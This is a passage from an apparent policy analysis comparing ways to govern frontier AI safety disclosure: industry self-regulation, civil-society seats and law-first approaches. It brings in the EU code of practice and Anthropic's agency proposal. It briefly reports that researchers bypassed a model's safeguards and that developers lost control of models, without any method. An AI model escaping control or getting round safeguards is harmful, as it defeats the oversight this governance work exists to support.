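| Penalty | Fine, suspension or expulsion | Exclusion from the US market, once the test is compulsory | Not set out |
| Civil-society seats | None reserved for NGOs | None mentioned | None mentioned |

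### What the White House Accord says about auditors

On 29 September 2026, five days after the first report about SAFA, President Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The accord is two pages long, one of them signatures, and creates no legal duties, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). Trump called it morally binding.

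The companies agreed to four layers of control. Each company will monitor its models' abilities and behaviour, and an internal team will check that the monitoring works. An "independent external auditor or evaluator" will then assess whether the controls are "operating as intended" (quoted in The Western Journal, *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*, 2026). An independent committee of the company's board will receive the reports and make sure any problems get fixed.

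The auditor clause is weaker than it may sound. Kumari notes in *US AI accord* that it provides for no common auditor or testing method, so each company can choose its own. "As intended" also seems to mean as the company intended, so an auditor could truthfully report success if a developer designed a weak control for cyberattacks and it worked as designed. The reports go to the company's own board, and the four clauses do not require anyone to publish them. Illinois's audit law at least requires a public summary and forbids the developer from tying the auditor's pay to the result.

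The companies also promised to meet regularly to establish standards and best practices, which could fill some of these gaps, though the clause mentions only the companies. Two weeks later, Londono (2026) argued for this approach in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, a post for the libertarian Cato Institute. He welcomed the voluntary joint commitment by the White House and leading AI companies as a path towards a standard for self-regulation, although he thought it left important questions open.

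### The missing supervisor

Without a supervisor, SAFA would resemble FINRA much less than its backers suggest. Nobody outside the industry could reject a weak rule, and a company could leave after an unfavourable decision and keep selling its models.

Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, thinks a federal supervisor would not solve the problem. He argues that since the Supreme Court decided *Trump v. Slaughter* in June 2026, every federal agency except the Federal Reserve answers to the White House. A president could dismiss an AI supervisor who refused to favour a friendly company. If he is right, the SEC has lost much of its independence too, so even FINRA now has a less reliable supervisor than its designers intended.

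He proposes accounting as a better model. Professional bodies founded an international committee for accounting standards in 1973, and he calls it a "club" for about its first 25 years. It changed when the SEC refused to recognise its rules. From 2001 the standards board's members worked full-time, gave up ties to their firms and drew salaries from a foundation they did not control. In 2009 a group of public regulators gained a veto over appointments to the board, but no other power over it. More than 140 jurisdictions now require companies to use the standards.

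SAFA could adopt most of this without waiting for Congress. It could ban its board members from working for developers or holding their shares, and let regulators from several countries veto appointments so that no single president controlled them. But the accounting committee reformed itself only because it wanted the SEC's recognition in the world's largest capital market, and companies follow accounting standards largely because the law requires it. The example is therefore better evidence that a private body can write good rules than that it can work without government power.

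In the 2025 paper *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, proposed that government license private bodies to certify developers. Joining would be voluntary, but certified developers would gain protection from lawsuits over harm that their customers cause by misusing their models. Ball argues that private bodies can recruit experts and revise their standards faster than legislators can, and that several of them could try different approaches. He wants clear standards set in advance rather than rules that judges make case by case after something has gone wrong.

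Ball's proposal gives reluctant developers a reason to join, which SAFA's backers have yet to do. It also creates a risk that developers will choose the most lenient certifier. Credit-rating agencies, whose income came from the firms they rated, gave high ratings to many mortgage securities that collapsed in 2008. As a safeguard, Ball would let the government withdraw a lax body's licence, and the body's members would presumably then lose their legal protection. This could work only if the government has enough expertise to recognise a lax body, and the shortage of such expertise is one of the main reasons for private governance.

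Ball's plan would also take power away from outsiders. In Ayres and Braithwaite's theory, civil-society groups can bargain because they can go to court. Under Ball's plan, someone harmed by a misused model would lose a possible claim against a certified developer, along with some of the evidence that a lawsuit can force a company to hand over.

### Antitrust law

The Straits Times reported that the chief executive of Cohere, a Canadian AI company, accused the largest American developers of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. He accepted that AI needs guardrails but objected to a few companies writing them. According to 李, some people in the industry share this worry about SAFA, especially on behalf of open-source developers.

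American antitrust law forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts usually judge technical standards by weighing their benefits against the harm to competition, so a common form for reporting incidents would probably be legal. An agreement to delay new models would be much riskier. In 1978 an association of engineers told the Supreme Court that its ban on competitive bidding protected the public from unsafe buildings. The Court ruled that competitors cannot justify such a ban by arguing that competition is dangerous. Hassabis wants the body to be able to coordinate a slowdown, which looks uncomfortably similar to the engineers' ban.

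SEC oversight gives stock exchanges and brokers' organisations more freedom under antitrust law. In *Silver v. New York Stock Exchange* (1963), the exchange made its members cut their private telephone lines to a Texas broker without giving him an explanation or a hearing. The Supreme Court found that this violated antitrust law, partly because the SEC had no power to review the exchange's decision. In 1975 the Court let exchanges fix commission rates, which would normally be plainly illegal, because the SEC supervised those rates.

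SAFA's lack of a supervisor is therefore a legal problem as well as a political one. If SAFA refused to accredit a rival's auditor, the rival could sue, and SAFA could not show that a public agency had approved the decision. The stalled executive order might not have fixed this, since the brokers' protection comes from an act of Congress.

Hassabis partly answers the charge of a cartel. Under his proposal, any organisation whose models meet the benchmarks could become a recognised frontier developer, and start-ups with weaker models would not have to pay for the tests. This answers the concern fairly well for small companies, but less well for a company like Cohere if it gets close to the frontier. Because the body would develop its first tests in consultation with the frontier developers, Cohere would then have to pass tests that its larger rivals helped to design.

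A narrower remit would also help, as would leaving decisions to staff with no stake in any developer. A 2004 federal law gives some protection to standards organisations whose procedures are open and consensus-based, balance different interests and allow appeals. Courts must weigh the benefits of their standards, and an organisation that notifies the authorities in advance faces lower damages. A board of three developers would struggle to show a balance of interests, and voting seats for civil society and smaller companies might make this easier. But the law protects only the organisation, so participating companies could still face full damages.

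### Meta and the other holdouts

Zuckerberg has rejected industry-wide coordination on safety standards. According to ETV Bharat, Meta's position is that no public or private body should govern AI and that each company should be responsible for its own products. Huang similarly regards safety as an engineering problem for companies to solve themselves. This view has some merit, because a common standard can spread a mistake across the industry. If every developer uses the same flawed test for deception, all of them may miss the same danger.

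But separate standards make disclosures hard to compare, and customers may conclude that the company with the least demanding standard has the safest models.

李 reports that SAFA's backers expect to begin without Meta and to apply the standards to its models if those models reach the threshold. They have not explained how they would apply the standards to a company that refuses to join. Hassabis hopes that developers will take part for the prestige of being tested. That prestige might attract a new company, but Meta hardly needs it. TechCentral raises the same difficulty about Chinese developers, whom Hassabis also wants to cover.

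Tom Wheeler, a former chair of the Federal Communications Commission, doubts that any voluntary scheme will be enough. According to TechCentral, he said that without a penalty the result is "only a suggestion, not a standard", and noted that international standards bodies in banking and against money laundering worked because ignoring them carried penalties.

The Accord suggests that Meta may be more flexible than its public position implies. Zuckerberg signed it, praised its "multiple layers of audits and reviews", and thereby committed Meta to meeting its competitors to work on standards. He may see no contradiction, because each company still chooses its own auditor and remains responsible for itself. Meta might accept a shared reporting format on those terms. Letting SAFA decide whether Meta's disclosures are good enough would be a much larger concession, and Meta can refuse it without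 serious consequences unless a law or major customers require SAFA's approval.

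## The case for law first, with civil society outside or advising

Meta can ignore SAFA because no law obliges it to join. People who want law first think every voluntary body shares this weakness, including one that gives civil society half the votes. They want a public authority to compel disclosure, check it and punish false statements. Civil-society organisations would advise the authority, or stay outside it and campaign, publish their own research and go to court. People who hold this view think a seat on a voluntary board usually does an organisation more harm than good, because it takes up staff time and adds the organisation's credibility to decisions that companies can block.

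### A decade of research on voluntary bodies

The main evidence is MSI Integrity's *Not Fit-for-Purpose* (2020), a study of 40 multi-stakeholder initiatives, including EITI and the Global Network Initiative, that set international standards in fields such as farming, mining and clothing. Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic writes in *Clinic-incubated org documents systemic failure of business and human rights tool* that MSI Integrity started because NGOs and government officials wanted someone independent to find out whether such initiatives worked. Over ten years, its researchers interviewed hundreds of people, observed meetings and analysed more than 1,500 pages of procedures. They concluded that the initiatives can help companies and campaigners learn from and trust each other, but do not hold companies to account.

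| What the researchers looked for | What they found |
|---|---|
| People affected by the companies' operations on the board | 13% of the initiatives that disclosed who sat there, and nowhere a majority |
| Published monitoring reports | Half of the initiatives reviewed that monitor their members |
| A public list of suspended or expelled members | 11 of the 18 initiatives that can discipline members |
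| Published outcomes of complaints | 7 of the 27 initiatives that take complaints |
| A direct measurement, within five years, of the effect on the people the standard should protect | 5 of the 20 oldest initiatives |

In MSI Integrity's 2017 survey of multi-stakeholder initiatives, 98% of the boards included both companies and civil society, yet many of the initiatives were secretive about their own work. If half of them do not publish their monitoring reports, a body for AI safety disclosures would need a written duty to publish its findings.

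The standards were often vague as well. Of eight prominent initiatives covering supply chains, more than half encouraged or mentioned a living or fair wage, but only one required companies to pay a living wage by a fixed date. An AI standard could fail in the same way if it encouraged developers to report failed tests but didn't require them to. More than three-quarters of the initiatives also used words like "fair" or "sustainable" in their names or missions, and few shoppers or officials have time to check what the standards cover. A developer could similarly advertise its membership of a safety body whose standard covered only the format of reports.

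### Why the process favours things as they are

MSI Integrity explains these results mostly by how the boards work. Civil-society members usually want change, which requires majority or consensus support. Companies that are content with the current rules only have to withhold their agreement, so a veto is more useful to them.

The work is also technical and slow. A large company can assign staff to read drafts and attend working groups for years, while an NGO may have one person to cover several boards. Delay is therefore harder on the NGO, and a company that opposes a reform can cause delay by asking for another round of discussion. Civil-society organisations also disagree among themselves, so they have to spend time agreeing on a common position before they can negotiate with others.

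The imbalance in staff would probably be worse in frontier AI, where the developers employ many of the people who understand the tests. The veto may do less harm, because even if a board failed to agree, developers in California would still have to publish what SB 53 requires. Developers may also want some changes, such as a single reporting format to replace several.

### What the study cannot show

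The study has no comparison group. Child labour and forced labour continued in industries that the initiatives covered, but people tend to set up initiatives where abuses are already bad. Nobody knows whether the abuses would have been worse without the initiatives. To find out, researchers would need to compare similar companies inside and outside an initiative, or the same companies before and after joining.

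Most of the oldest initiatives had not measured their effects recently. That is a serious criticism of how their managers ran them, but it does not show that they had no effect. Outside research is mostly on farming and forestry initiatives, and MSI Integrity describes those studies as mixed and inconclusive. It describes the evidence on government transparency initiatives as sparse. MSI Integrity's director, Amelia Evans, went further than this evidence supports when she told the Guardian that companies had captured the initiatives and that they were "destined to fail".

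The researchers also did not compare the initiatives with public regulators. They recommend regulation, though not as a panacea, but they did not count how many regulators publish their inspection reports. The three American states with frontier AI laws all keep individual incident reports confidential, so a public authority might not be much more open.

To comply with a human-rights standard such as a rule against child labour, a clothing company may have to change how hundreds of suppliers behave, whereas a disclosure rule requires a developer to publish a document. Anyone can check whether the developer has published it, but checking whether it is true is much harder. The findings about how boards run themselves should apply fairly well to AI, but the findings about whether abuses stopped should apply much less.

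MSI Integrity's practical advice is more moderate than its report's title. It would keep the initiatives as places to experiment and build trust. But it recommends that governments treat a new initiative as a sign of a gap in the law, and that they not accept membership as proof that a company has taken proper care. The advice about membership is directly relevant to the American state laws, which require developers to explain how they incorporate "industry-consensus best practices". If officials accepted membership of a weak body as a sufficient explanation, the body would weaken the law.

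### Bennett Freeman's reply

Bennett Freeman, who had helped create or run four of the initiatives, responded to the study in an essay for Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic. As an American diplomat, he led the negotiations on security at oil and mining sites that produced the Voluntary Principles on Security and Human Rights. He later co-founded the Global Network Initiative, and he was an early board member of EITI and the Fair Labor Association, which sets standards for clothing factories.

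Freeman thinks MSI Integrity judged the initiatives against an aim their founders never had. The founders meant to supplement governments that could not or would not act, and hoped law would follow where possible. He adds that it is hard to prove a violation did not happen or a life was saved. The initiatives do at least make companies show NGOs and other members what they have done to meet the standard, which a company acting alone would not have to do.

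He concedes a flaw in each of the four. The Fair Labor Association had no trade unions on its board. The Voluntary Principles were not open enough to outsiders. Some governments in EITI harassed the anti-corruption activists who were supposed to be their partners. People thought the Global Network Initiative protected online privacy in general, but it dealt only with government demands, not with companies' own use of customers' data.

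Freeman had an interest in defending his own work, so his concessions are more credible than his defence. He and MSI Integrity disagree less than their titles suggest, since both want binding law and see some use for voluntary bodies. They differ on whether a voluntary body helps bring about a law or makes one seem unnecessary.

His argument is weaker for AI than for clothing or mining. He defends voluntary bodies as a way to fill a gap left by governments, but the EU and three American states have already passed disclosure laws for frontier AI. The gap remains in most other countries and at the US federal level, where there were only voluntary arrangements in late 2026.

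### Two organisations that gave up their seats

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American digital-rights group, helped found the Global Network Initiative in 2008 and left in October 2013, a few months after the first revelations about mass surveillance by the US National Security Agency. In its resignation letter, EFF (2013) explained that member companies could not tell even their fellow members about secret orders from the US government. EFF therefore no longer felt able to sign joint statements about the security of the companies' products. It also doubted that any audit, however independent, would uncover what a government had secretly made a company do.

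In its letter, EFF credited the Initiative with helping make companies more aware of censorship and surveillance, and noted that many now published transparency reports. But EFF preferred to work with companies directly and publish what it knew under its own name.

The Initiative responded publicly to the revelations by asking for a change in the law. Three weeks after EFF left, it praised six technology companies for urging senators to allow more transparency, and said that reform should also protect people outside the United States (Global Network Initiative, *GNI Applauds Tech Company Letter on Surveillance Reforms*, 2013). Later that November it signed an open letter to congressional leaders (Global Network Initiative, *Civil Society Groups and Tech Companies Call for Surveillance Reform*, 2013). So the Initiative and EFF agreed that the remedy was legal reform, which neither thought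 a board could provide.

A frontier developer could face similar limits if it tested a model with an intelligence agency and the results became classified. Civil-society board members would then approve disclosures without knowing what was missing. But EFF's experience also complicates the case for law first, because the government imposed the secrecy. A public authority with strong powers over AI could also use them to hide dangers.

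Access Now, an international digital-rights organisation, left Partnership on AI in October 2020 after about a year. It found "an increasingly smaller role for civil society" there, and saw no sign that the Partnership had changed its member companies' attitudes or got them to consult civil society regularly. Non-profits and similar groups made up more than half of the Partnership's roughly 100 members at the time, but this majority gave them little influence over the companies.

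Access Now also wanted a ban on facial recognition and other technology for mass biometric surveillance, and recognised that the Partnership would never agree to one. Amazon and Microsoft, two of the best-known sellers of facial recognition, were members. A consensus body that includes a product's sellers is unlikely to call for a ban on it, so this part of the complaint shows that the Partnership was poorly suited to Access Now's goal more than that it was badly run. Disclosure leaves more room for compromise, because the parties can bargain over how much detail to publish and when.

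The Partnership's executive director, Terah Lyons, replied in VentureBeat's *Access Now resigns from Partnership on AI due to lack of change* (2020) that changing an industry's practices takes a long time, and that the Partnership had been running programmes for only two years. She pointed to Facebook's and Microsoft's part in a competition to detect faked videos. On facial recognition, she said the Partnership chose case by case where it could have most effect. She also said that work on fairness and transparency had influenced companies. Her request for patience was reasonable for so young an organisation, but outsiders could not check the claimed influence because she declined to name the companies.

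Two resignations are not enough to show that seats are generally not worth holding. Amnesty International and the American Civil Liberties Union, which also campaigned against facial recognition, were still members of the Partnership when Access Now left. EFF was still a member too, although it had given up its seat at the Global Network Initiative seven years earlier. These organisations presumably thought that membership was worthwhile in one body and not in another.

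### Amodei's agency

Amodei (2026), in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, argued that AI policy was at least a year behind the technology. The essay came out on 10 June with a detailed legislative proposal from his company. It draws a comparison with the Federal Aviation Administration, which certifies aircraft before they carry passengers and can ground them afterwards. OpenAI had published its own plan eight days earlier, but *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Institute for Security and Technology, 2026) points out that the evaluator in that plan could not block a release.

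The proposal by Anthropic (2026) covers developers that train models with more than 10<sup>25</sup> computing operations, a tenth of the threshold in the American state laws. To be covered, a developer must also earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research. Covered developers would have to assess four risks: biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, and automated AI research that could make the other three worse.

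Besides a safety framework and system cards, the developer would publish a risk report at least every six months. Anthropic proposes that a reader with only the public version should be able to reach much the same conclusion about the level of risk as someone who has seen everything. The developer would also certify each year that it had followed its framework, and would pay a penalty for a material misrepresentation.

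An independent evaluator would read the unredacted report, get access to the developer's most capable models and question its staff. It would then publish a review saying whether the cuts in the public version were justified and whether it disagreed with the developer about the risk. It could generally publish anything that wasn't confidential, including complaints about how the developer had treated it. The government could rate evaluators and assign the best ones at random, so that developers couldn't choose the most lenient.

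Anthropic is less definite about how to block a model, and offers a range of options. In the main one, an agency could act after finding any of four violations:

- The developer did not complete or publish the required documents.
- The evaluator was unqualified or had a conflict of interest.
- The evaluator had too little time or access.
- The developer's risk assessment or the evaluator found a significant risk of catastrophe, even with the safeguards in place.

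The agency could then seek fines, stop the developer from releasing further models until it had corrected the violation, or in extreme cases restrict a model already in use. This system is looser than the aviation comparison suggests, because the developer does not seem to need a certificate before each release. It also depends heavily on disclosure, since three of the four violations concern missing documents or a poor evaluation, and the agency would learn about the fourth from what the developer and evaluator had written.

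Anthropic also suggests limits on the agency, which might have to go to court for every remedy, treat equally capable models alike, and act only on the listed violations, never on its own estimate of the risk. The last limit would prevent the agency from acting on a danger its own scientists had spotted if the developer and a competent evaluator had both missed it. But dropping that limit would let a president more easily use the agency against a company he disliked. The export controls on two Anthropic models that same month showed that this worry was plausible. According to TechCentral, the controls followed a report that Amazon researchers had bypassed one model's safeguards, and Anthropic said that less capable rival models could do the same things.

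Civil society would have a small formal role. In its annual review of which developers the law should cover, the agency would seek input from civil society, industry, academics and government bodies. Civil society might gain more informally, because NGOs could use regular risk reports and critical reviews, employees could report dangers without losing their jobs, and a non-profit with the right skills could qualify as an evaluator. Anthropic also opposes giving developers immunity for complying with the federal rules, so people harmed by a model could still sue under state law. Ball's plan would remove some of those claims.

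Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reported that Anthropic's proposals went far beyond anything under serious consideration in Washington, and predicted that critics would accuse the company of using strict rules to protect its own lead. The size thresholds protect small companies from this, but not a company just large enough to be covered by the rules. The former White House adviser Sriram Krishnan ruled out an agency like the one that approves medicines. Anthropic admits that there are not yet enough mature independent evaluators, so even a willing Congress could not create a working system immediately.

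### The EU's Advisory Forum

The European Union has already legislated, and its AI Act gives civil society a formal advisory role. The European Commission appointed 174 members to the AI Act Advisory Forum on 1 June 2026, from more than 700 applicants. The EU's fundamental rights agency, its cybersecurity agency and three European standards organisations also sit on the forum as permanent members.

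The EU AI Act requires its Advisory Forum to balance commercial and non-commercial interests. ECNL's *Four things to know about the EU AI Act Advisory Forum* (2026) counts 36 members from registered non-profits, about a fifth of the Forum. ECNL, a legal organisation that supports civil society and has a member on the Forum, thinks this falls short of the requirement. However, the commercial share is probably smaller than four-fifths, since academics also sit on the Forum.

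The Forum started late. Applications closed in September 2025, and seven months later civil-society groups complained that they still had no results or timetable (*Joint letter to challenge the delay and limited transparency*, Statewatch, 2026). By its first meeting, on 19 June 2026, the Forum had missed the chance to advise on amendments to the act and on guidelines for high-risk systems. An advisory body can do little about this kind of delay, because the officials it advises decide when it starts.

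On 16 November, members adopted rules of procedure that set out how the Forum makes decisions. They also elected Laura Lázaro Cabrera as co-chair for the non-commercial members and Catarina Santos Nunes of Starkdata, a Portuguese software company, as co-chair for the commercial members, both for two years. According to the European Commission, the AI Office asked members at the meeting to discuss either AI companions or AI agents. Neither topic is directly about what frontier developers must disclose.

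The Forum can set up sub-groups, invite outside experts and publish an annual report. *The Advisory Forum* (artificialintelligenceact.eu, 2026) explains that the Commission must consult the Forum when preparing requests for technical standards or drafting its own specifications. This may be the Forum's most useful power, because companies can use such standards to show that they comply with the act. Otherwise, the Forum may prepare opinions "at the request of the Board or the Commission" (European Commission, *Article 67*). The Board consists of the member states. The Commission does not have to take the Forum's advice.

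On frontier models, the Commission relies more on a separate Scientific Panel of 60 independent experts. Some work for civil-society organisations, but all sit in a personal capacity and have signed a declaration of confidentiality, according to the European Commission's *AI Scientific Panel*. The panel held a special meeting on 9 October 2026 about incidents in which developers had lost control of models. So even in the EU, the advisers closest to the most sensitive questions about frontier AI do not represent any organisation.

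### Five disagreements about facts

Supporters of the three views disagree partly about who should decide how much risk the public bears, which evidence cannot settle. They also disagree about what would happen in practice, and the record of older bodies can help with that. The record may not favour the same view on every question, since a board that writes a good standard could still be very bad at punishing anyone who breaks it.

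| Question | Supporters of shared control | Supporters of an expert body | Supporters of law first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can companies and civil society agree on a standard precise enough to be useful? | Yes, if they start with something narrow | Experts would write a better one, and faster | They will tend to agree on vague wording |
| How often does a consensus rule end in deadlock? | Decisions are slow, but members stick to them | Too often for tests that need frequent updates | Often, and companies gain from the delay |
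| Can the body find out whether a disclosure is true? | Yes, if civil society sees what the regulator sees | Only if specialists test the models themselves | Only with legal power to demand evidence |
| Can lay participants judge technical safety claims? | Yes, with full information and paid advisers | Rarely, so experts should decide | Well enough to advise, while officials and evaluators do the checking |
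| Can the body punish a developer, and does that change what developers do? | Yes, if members can also go to court | Yes, once the market is closed to models that fail | Only if a regulator or court can impose the penalty |

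## Whether negotiation among stakeholders produces a useful disclosure standard

A disclosure standard is useful only if someone can tell whether a developer has followed it. An official can check whether a developer reported a death within ten days, but the two can argue about whether it did so "promptly". Those who want law to come first expect companies and civil society to settle on words like "promptly", since neither side then has to give way.

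Four standards help to test this prediction: the EU's code of practice, the G7's reporting framework, Partnership on AI's guidance and EITI's standard.

### Who wrote the EU code

A developer can sign the EU's code and follow it to demonstrate compliance with the AI Act, although signing is not conclusive proof.

Nearly 1,000 participants attended the opening meeting on 30 September 2024, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory's *First draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. Participants worked in four groups, on transparency and copyright, risk assessment, technical safeguards, and governance. Developers also had separate workshops with the code's drafters.

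The AI Office selected the thirteen chairs and vice-chairs for the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice for their expertise and independence, including a lack of financial interests. They received 427 submissions to an initial consultation and another 354 on the first draft, about one for every three people at the opening meeting. The second draft came only five weeks after the first. The chairs warned in the European Commission's *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024) that suggestions they had accepted might still be dropped from the final version.

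This was a consultation in which no participant had a vote or a veto, and the chairs could keep a clause without the agreement of companies or civil society. Juha Heikkilä, a European Commission adviser quoted in ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), emphasised that more than 1,000 stakeholders had been involved, but that figure doesn't measure whether they changed anything. The chairs' explanations of their changes are better evidence of stakeholders' influence because they describe who objected to a clause and how the chairs responded.

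The final text appeared on 10 July 2025, just over nine months after the opening meeting and about ten weeks after the AI Act's deadline.

### Outside testing

The first draft would have required developers to ensure "sufficient independent expert testing before deployment" by bodies such as the AI Office or suitable outside evaluators. The Decoder's *EU AI office proposes external testing for large-scale models in first draft* noted that this went further than the AI Act, whose preamble mentions outside testing only as an alternative to internal testing.

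Developers objected that there were still few qualified testers, that testing might be unnecessary and onerous, and that the clause could become a system of advance approval. Other participants wanted compulsory testing with stricter rules. The chairs did not name these participants, but civil-society organisations were presumably among them. All sides wanted to know who would count as a qualified tester.

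The second draft was a compromise. A developer could skip outside assessment of a risk if it had the expertise to do the assessment itself and could show that its model added no risk beyond models already on the EU market. It could also disagree with outside assessors if it recorded the disagreement in its report.

Some in industry were dissatisfied with this. *Key opportunities for improvement in the EU AI Act's second draft*, an unsigned paper in the German parliament's lobbying register, opposed giving evaluators enough time, engineering support, computing budgets and "non-restrictive" access. It preferred looser arrangements after release, such as bug bounties, in which a company pays outsiders who find flaws.

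Nine of the thirteen experts wrote the final safety chapter. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) makes outside evaluation the default, with two exceptions. A developer can skip it if the new model is at least as safe as one that has already been through the process. To qualify, the new model must score no higher on relevant benchmarks, apart from minor gains that add no material risk, so a developer's most capable new model will rarely be exempt. A developer can also skip outside evaluation if it searched early for evaluators, for example with a public call open for 20 business days, but failed to appoint anyone qualified. It must then allow for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable.

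Supporters of testing therefore got it as the default, while companies kept some exceptions. The evaluators also kept most of the resources that the industry paper had objected to. Samwald and colleagues suggest at least 20 business days for most evaluations and, where appropriate, access to the version of the model with the fewest safeguards. A developer could still offer terms so poor that no good evaluator would accept them, but it would have to justify the missing evaluation to the AI Office, and an official could ask to see the public call.

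### Reports to the AI Office

In the first draft, each model would have its own safety report covering test results and the risks before and after safeguards. The final text specifies the report's contents much more exactly. For example, the developer must explain how it ran and scored each relevant test and include at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each test. An official can count the samples, and an expert can read them to judge whether the developer's interpretation of the results is reasonable.

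The rules on timing also changed between the second draft and the final version, mostly by becoming more definite.

| | Second draft, December 2024 | Final text, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| First report of a serious incident | "Without undue delay" | Within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| Keeping records of an incident | At least 12 months | At least five years |
| Reviewing whether the safety framework is adequate | At least every six months | At least every twelve months, or sooner if there is reason to doubt it |
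| Looking for an outside evaluator | A "good faith effort" | An early search, such as a public call open for 20 business days |

Participants generally supported incident reporting but asked the chairs to clarify what counted as an incident and how to report one. In the final text, developers have two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for other serious harm. A signatory would therefore probably have to report an intrusion like the one at Hugging Face within five days, even if it hurt nobody.

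Companies did better on the frequency of reviews. The industry paper had called the six-monthly reviews redundant and said they would take engineers away from safety work. The chairs made the reviews annual, but kept a requirement to update the report on each of a developer's most capable models every six months, unless the model has not changed or a more capable one is less than a month away. This sequence does not prove that lobbying caused the change.

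The second draft had also included performance indicators, such as giving outside assessors access to a released model within 30 days of a request. In the European Commission's *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), the chairs removed all the indicators and said they had sharpened the reporting commitments instead. This made the code less prescriptive about how developers work, which was one of the industry paper's main requests.

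The report on a new model is due by the day of release, so the AI Office may not receive it in time to study it before customers get the model. This deadline gave developers who feared a requirement for advance approval what they wanted.

### What the public gets

The clause on publication is much weaker. Developers must publish summaries of their frameworks and model reports only "if and insofar as necessary to assess and/or mitigate systemic risks". They can leave out sensitive commercial information and anything that would undermine their safeguards, but the summaries must include "high-level descriptions" of the risk assessment and the safeguards. The measure does not specify who decides whether publication is necessary, so the developer will presumably decide first and the AI Office may object.

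AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* is more favourable. It describes publication as a firm duty and the summaries as a significant improvement, since several companies had not released any safety framework. It also says that full publication with the dangerous details removed would be better. The summaries are an improvement, but the condition at the start of the clause makes the duty less firm than the article suggests.

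The same experts thus wrote precise duties towards the regulator but only a loose one towards the public. Civil-society organisations that rely on public documents benefited least from the process, even though they could comment on every draft.

The code is also more precise about documentation than about limits on risk. Every developer must assess four risks: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks, and harmful manipulation of people's beliefs or behaviour. But each developer sets its own criteria for how much risk is acceptable, and only has to describe and justify them. Samwald and colleagues define "best practice" as what developers accept as best. If SAFA gets going, its members could shape what the phrase means in Europe.

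### The G7 questionnaire

The OECD's questionnaire for the G7's Hiroshima process covers risk management, but also how organisations govern their AI work, what they tell users, how they mark AI-made content, what safety research they do, and how they advance global interests. The 20 organisations whose reports the OECD published in April 2025 ranged from multinational technology companies to small advisory firms and educational institutions, so not all of them were frontier developers.

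The answers are hard to compare, even when they are honest. According to *The HAIP Reporting Framework*, an article on the OECD's website based partly on interviews with 11 of the first 19 participants, some organisations didn't know whether to write about particular models or company-wide policy. Others didn't know whether to answer as a developer of AI or as a user of someone else's. Participants also wrote for different readers, including regulators, business customers and the general public.

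The definition of "advanced AI systems" was deliberately broad, which let small organisations take part, and the article warns that too much standardisation might discourage participation. Any voluntary scheme has this problem, because a company that dislikes a detailed question can stay away.

At a meeting in Tokyo in June 2025, researchers presented a draft system for scoring the reports, and several participants strongly objected. *G7 AI transparency reporting*, another article on the OECD's website, explains that they thought a ranking could penalise honesty and discourage companies from taking part. This objection holds if the score depends on test results, since a developer that admitted a failed test would rank below one that didn't disclose it. But a score for completeness would reward the honest developer. By opposing all rankings, participants also protected organisations that had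 written very little.

Participants suggested structured answers, a shared glossary, and separate questions for developers and for organisations that use their models. These changes would make the reports easier to compare. For frontier safety, the most useful change would probably be a separate set of questions for developers of the most capable models, because those questions could be detailed without deterring small advisory firms from taking part.

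### Partnership on AI's guidance

In 2023, Partnership on AI published guidance on foundation models, the large general-purpose models that other companies build products on. Its recommendations depend on how capable the model is and how the developer releases it. They are more specific than a general instruction to be responsible, but developers can choose which ones to follow.

There is more evidence about the Partnership's work on synthetic media, meaning images, video and audio that AI has made or substantially altered. *Regulating Reality* (Leibowicz, 2025) examines two projects. In one, the Partnership helped govern Facebook's competition to detect faked videos. In the other, it produced a voluntary framework for companies that create or distribute synthetic media, covering transparency, consent, and harmful and responsible uses. Eighteen institutions took part in at least one of the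 projects, including Microsoft, OpenAI, the BBC and the human rights group WITNESS.

Leibowicz interviewed 23 people. Thirteen came from the participating institutions: seven from industry, three from the media and only three from civil society. The other ten were policymakers in Europe and North America who had not been involved. She had led both projects and still worked for the Partnership, which she discussed at length. She acknowledged that people who had chosen to take part were likely to think well of such projects. Several others declined to be interviewed because of employer restrictions. The study is therefore a useful account of what insiders thought, but it can't show whether companies changed what they did.

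The criticisms are more informative than the praise, because these interviewees had reasons to be kind. An industry participant who had worked on voluntary commitments called them "not effective at motivating action of any kind" and was surprised by how hard it was to get even minimal agreement among companies. One policymaker said companies love voluntary standards because they can claim to follow them and nobody checks.

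Others thought the guidance was a useful first step towards legislation. It could appear before governments were ready to act, and it gave them wording that companies and campaigners had already discussed. A civil-society participant thought the Partnership had "just enough distance" from the companies that fund it. Interviewees also said that people from different sectors need time to build trust before they stop repeating their employers' positions. That was easier before ChatGPT, when there was less pressure to produce rules quickly. A new body for frontier AI would start under much more pressure.

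The interviews also suggest that specific duties can produce uninformative disclosures. A rule that companies must label AI-made content is easy to check, but most interviewees thought a label saying only "made with AI" gave viewers little information. The label could appear on a video with a harmless colour correction and be missing from a misleading video made without AI. A safety standard could have the same flaw if it only required developers to say whether they had tested for biological risk. Every developer could truthfully answer yes without disclosing how hard the test was or what it found.

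### EITI's seven years on company owners

EITI's standard has grown well beyond payments and revenues. In 2013 EITI encouraged countries to publish their contracts with companies, and in 2019 it made this compulsory for contracts signed or changed from 2021. It also began to require the names of the people who ultimately own or control the companies, known as beneficial owners.

The rule on owners closed a serious gap, because payments and revenues can match while the company with the drilling licence secretly belongs to the official who awarded it. The campaign group Global Witness calculated that companies with obscure owners had received assets worth $4 billion in four African countries.

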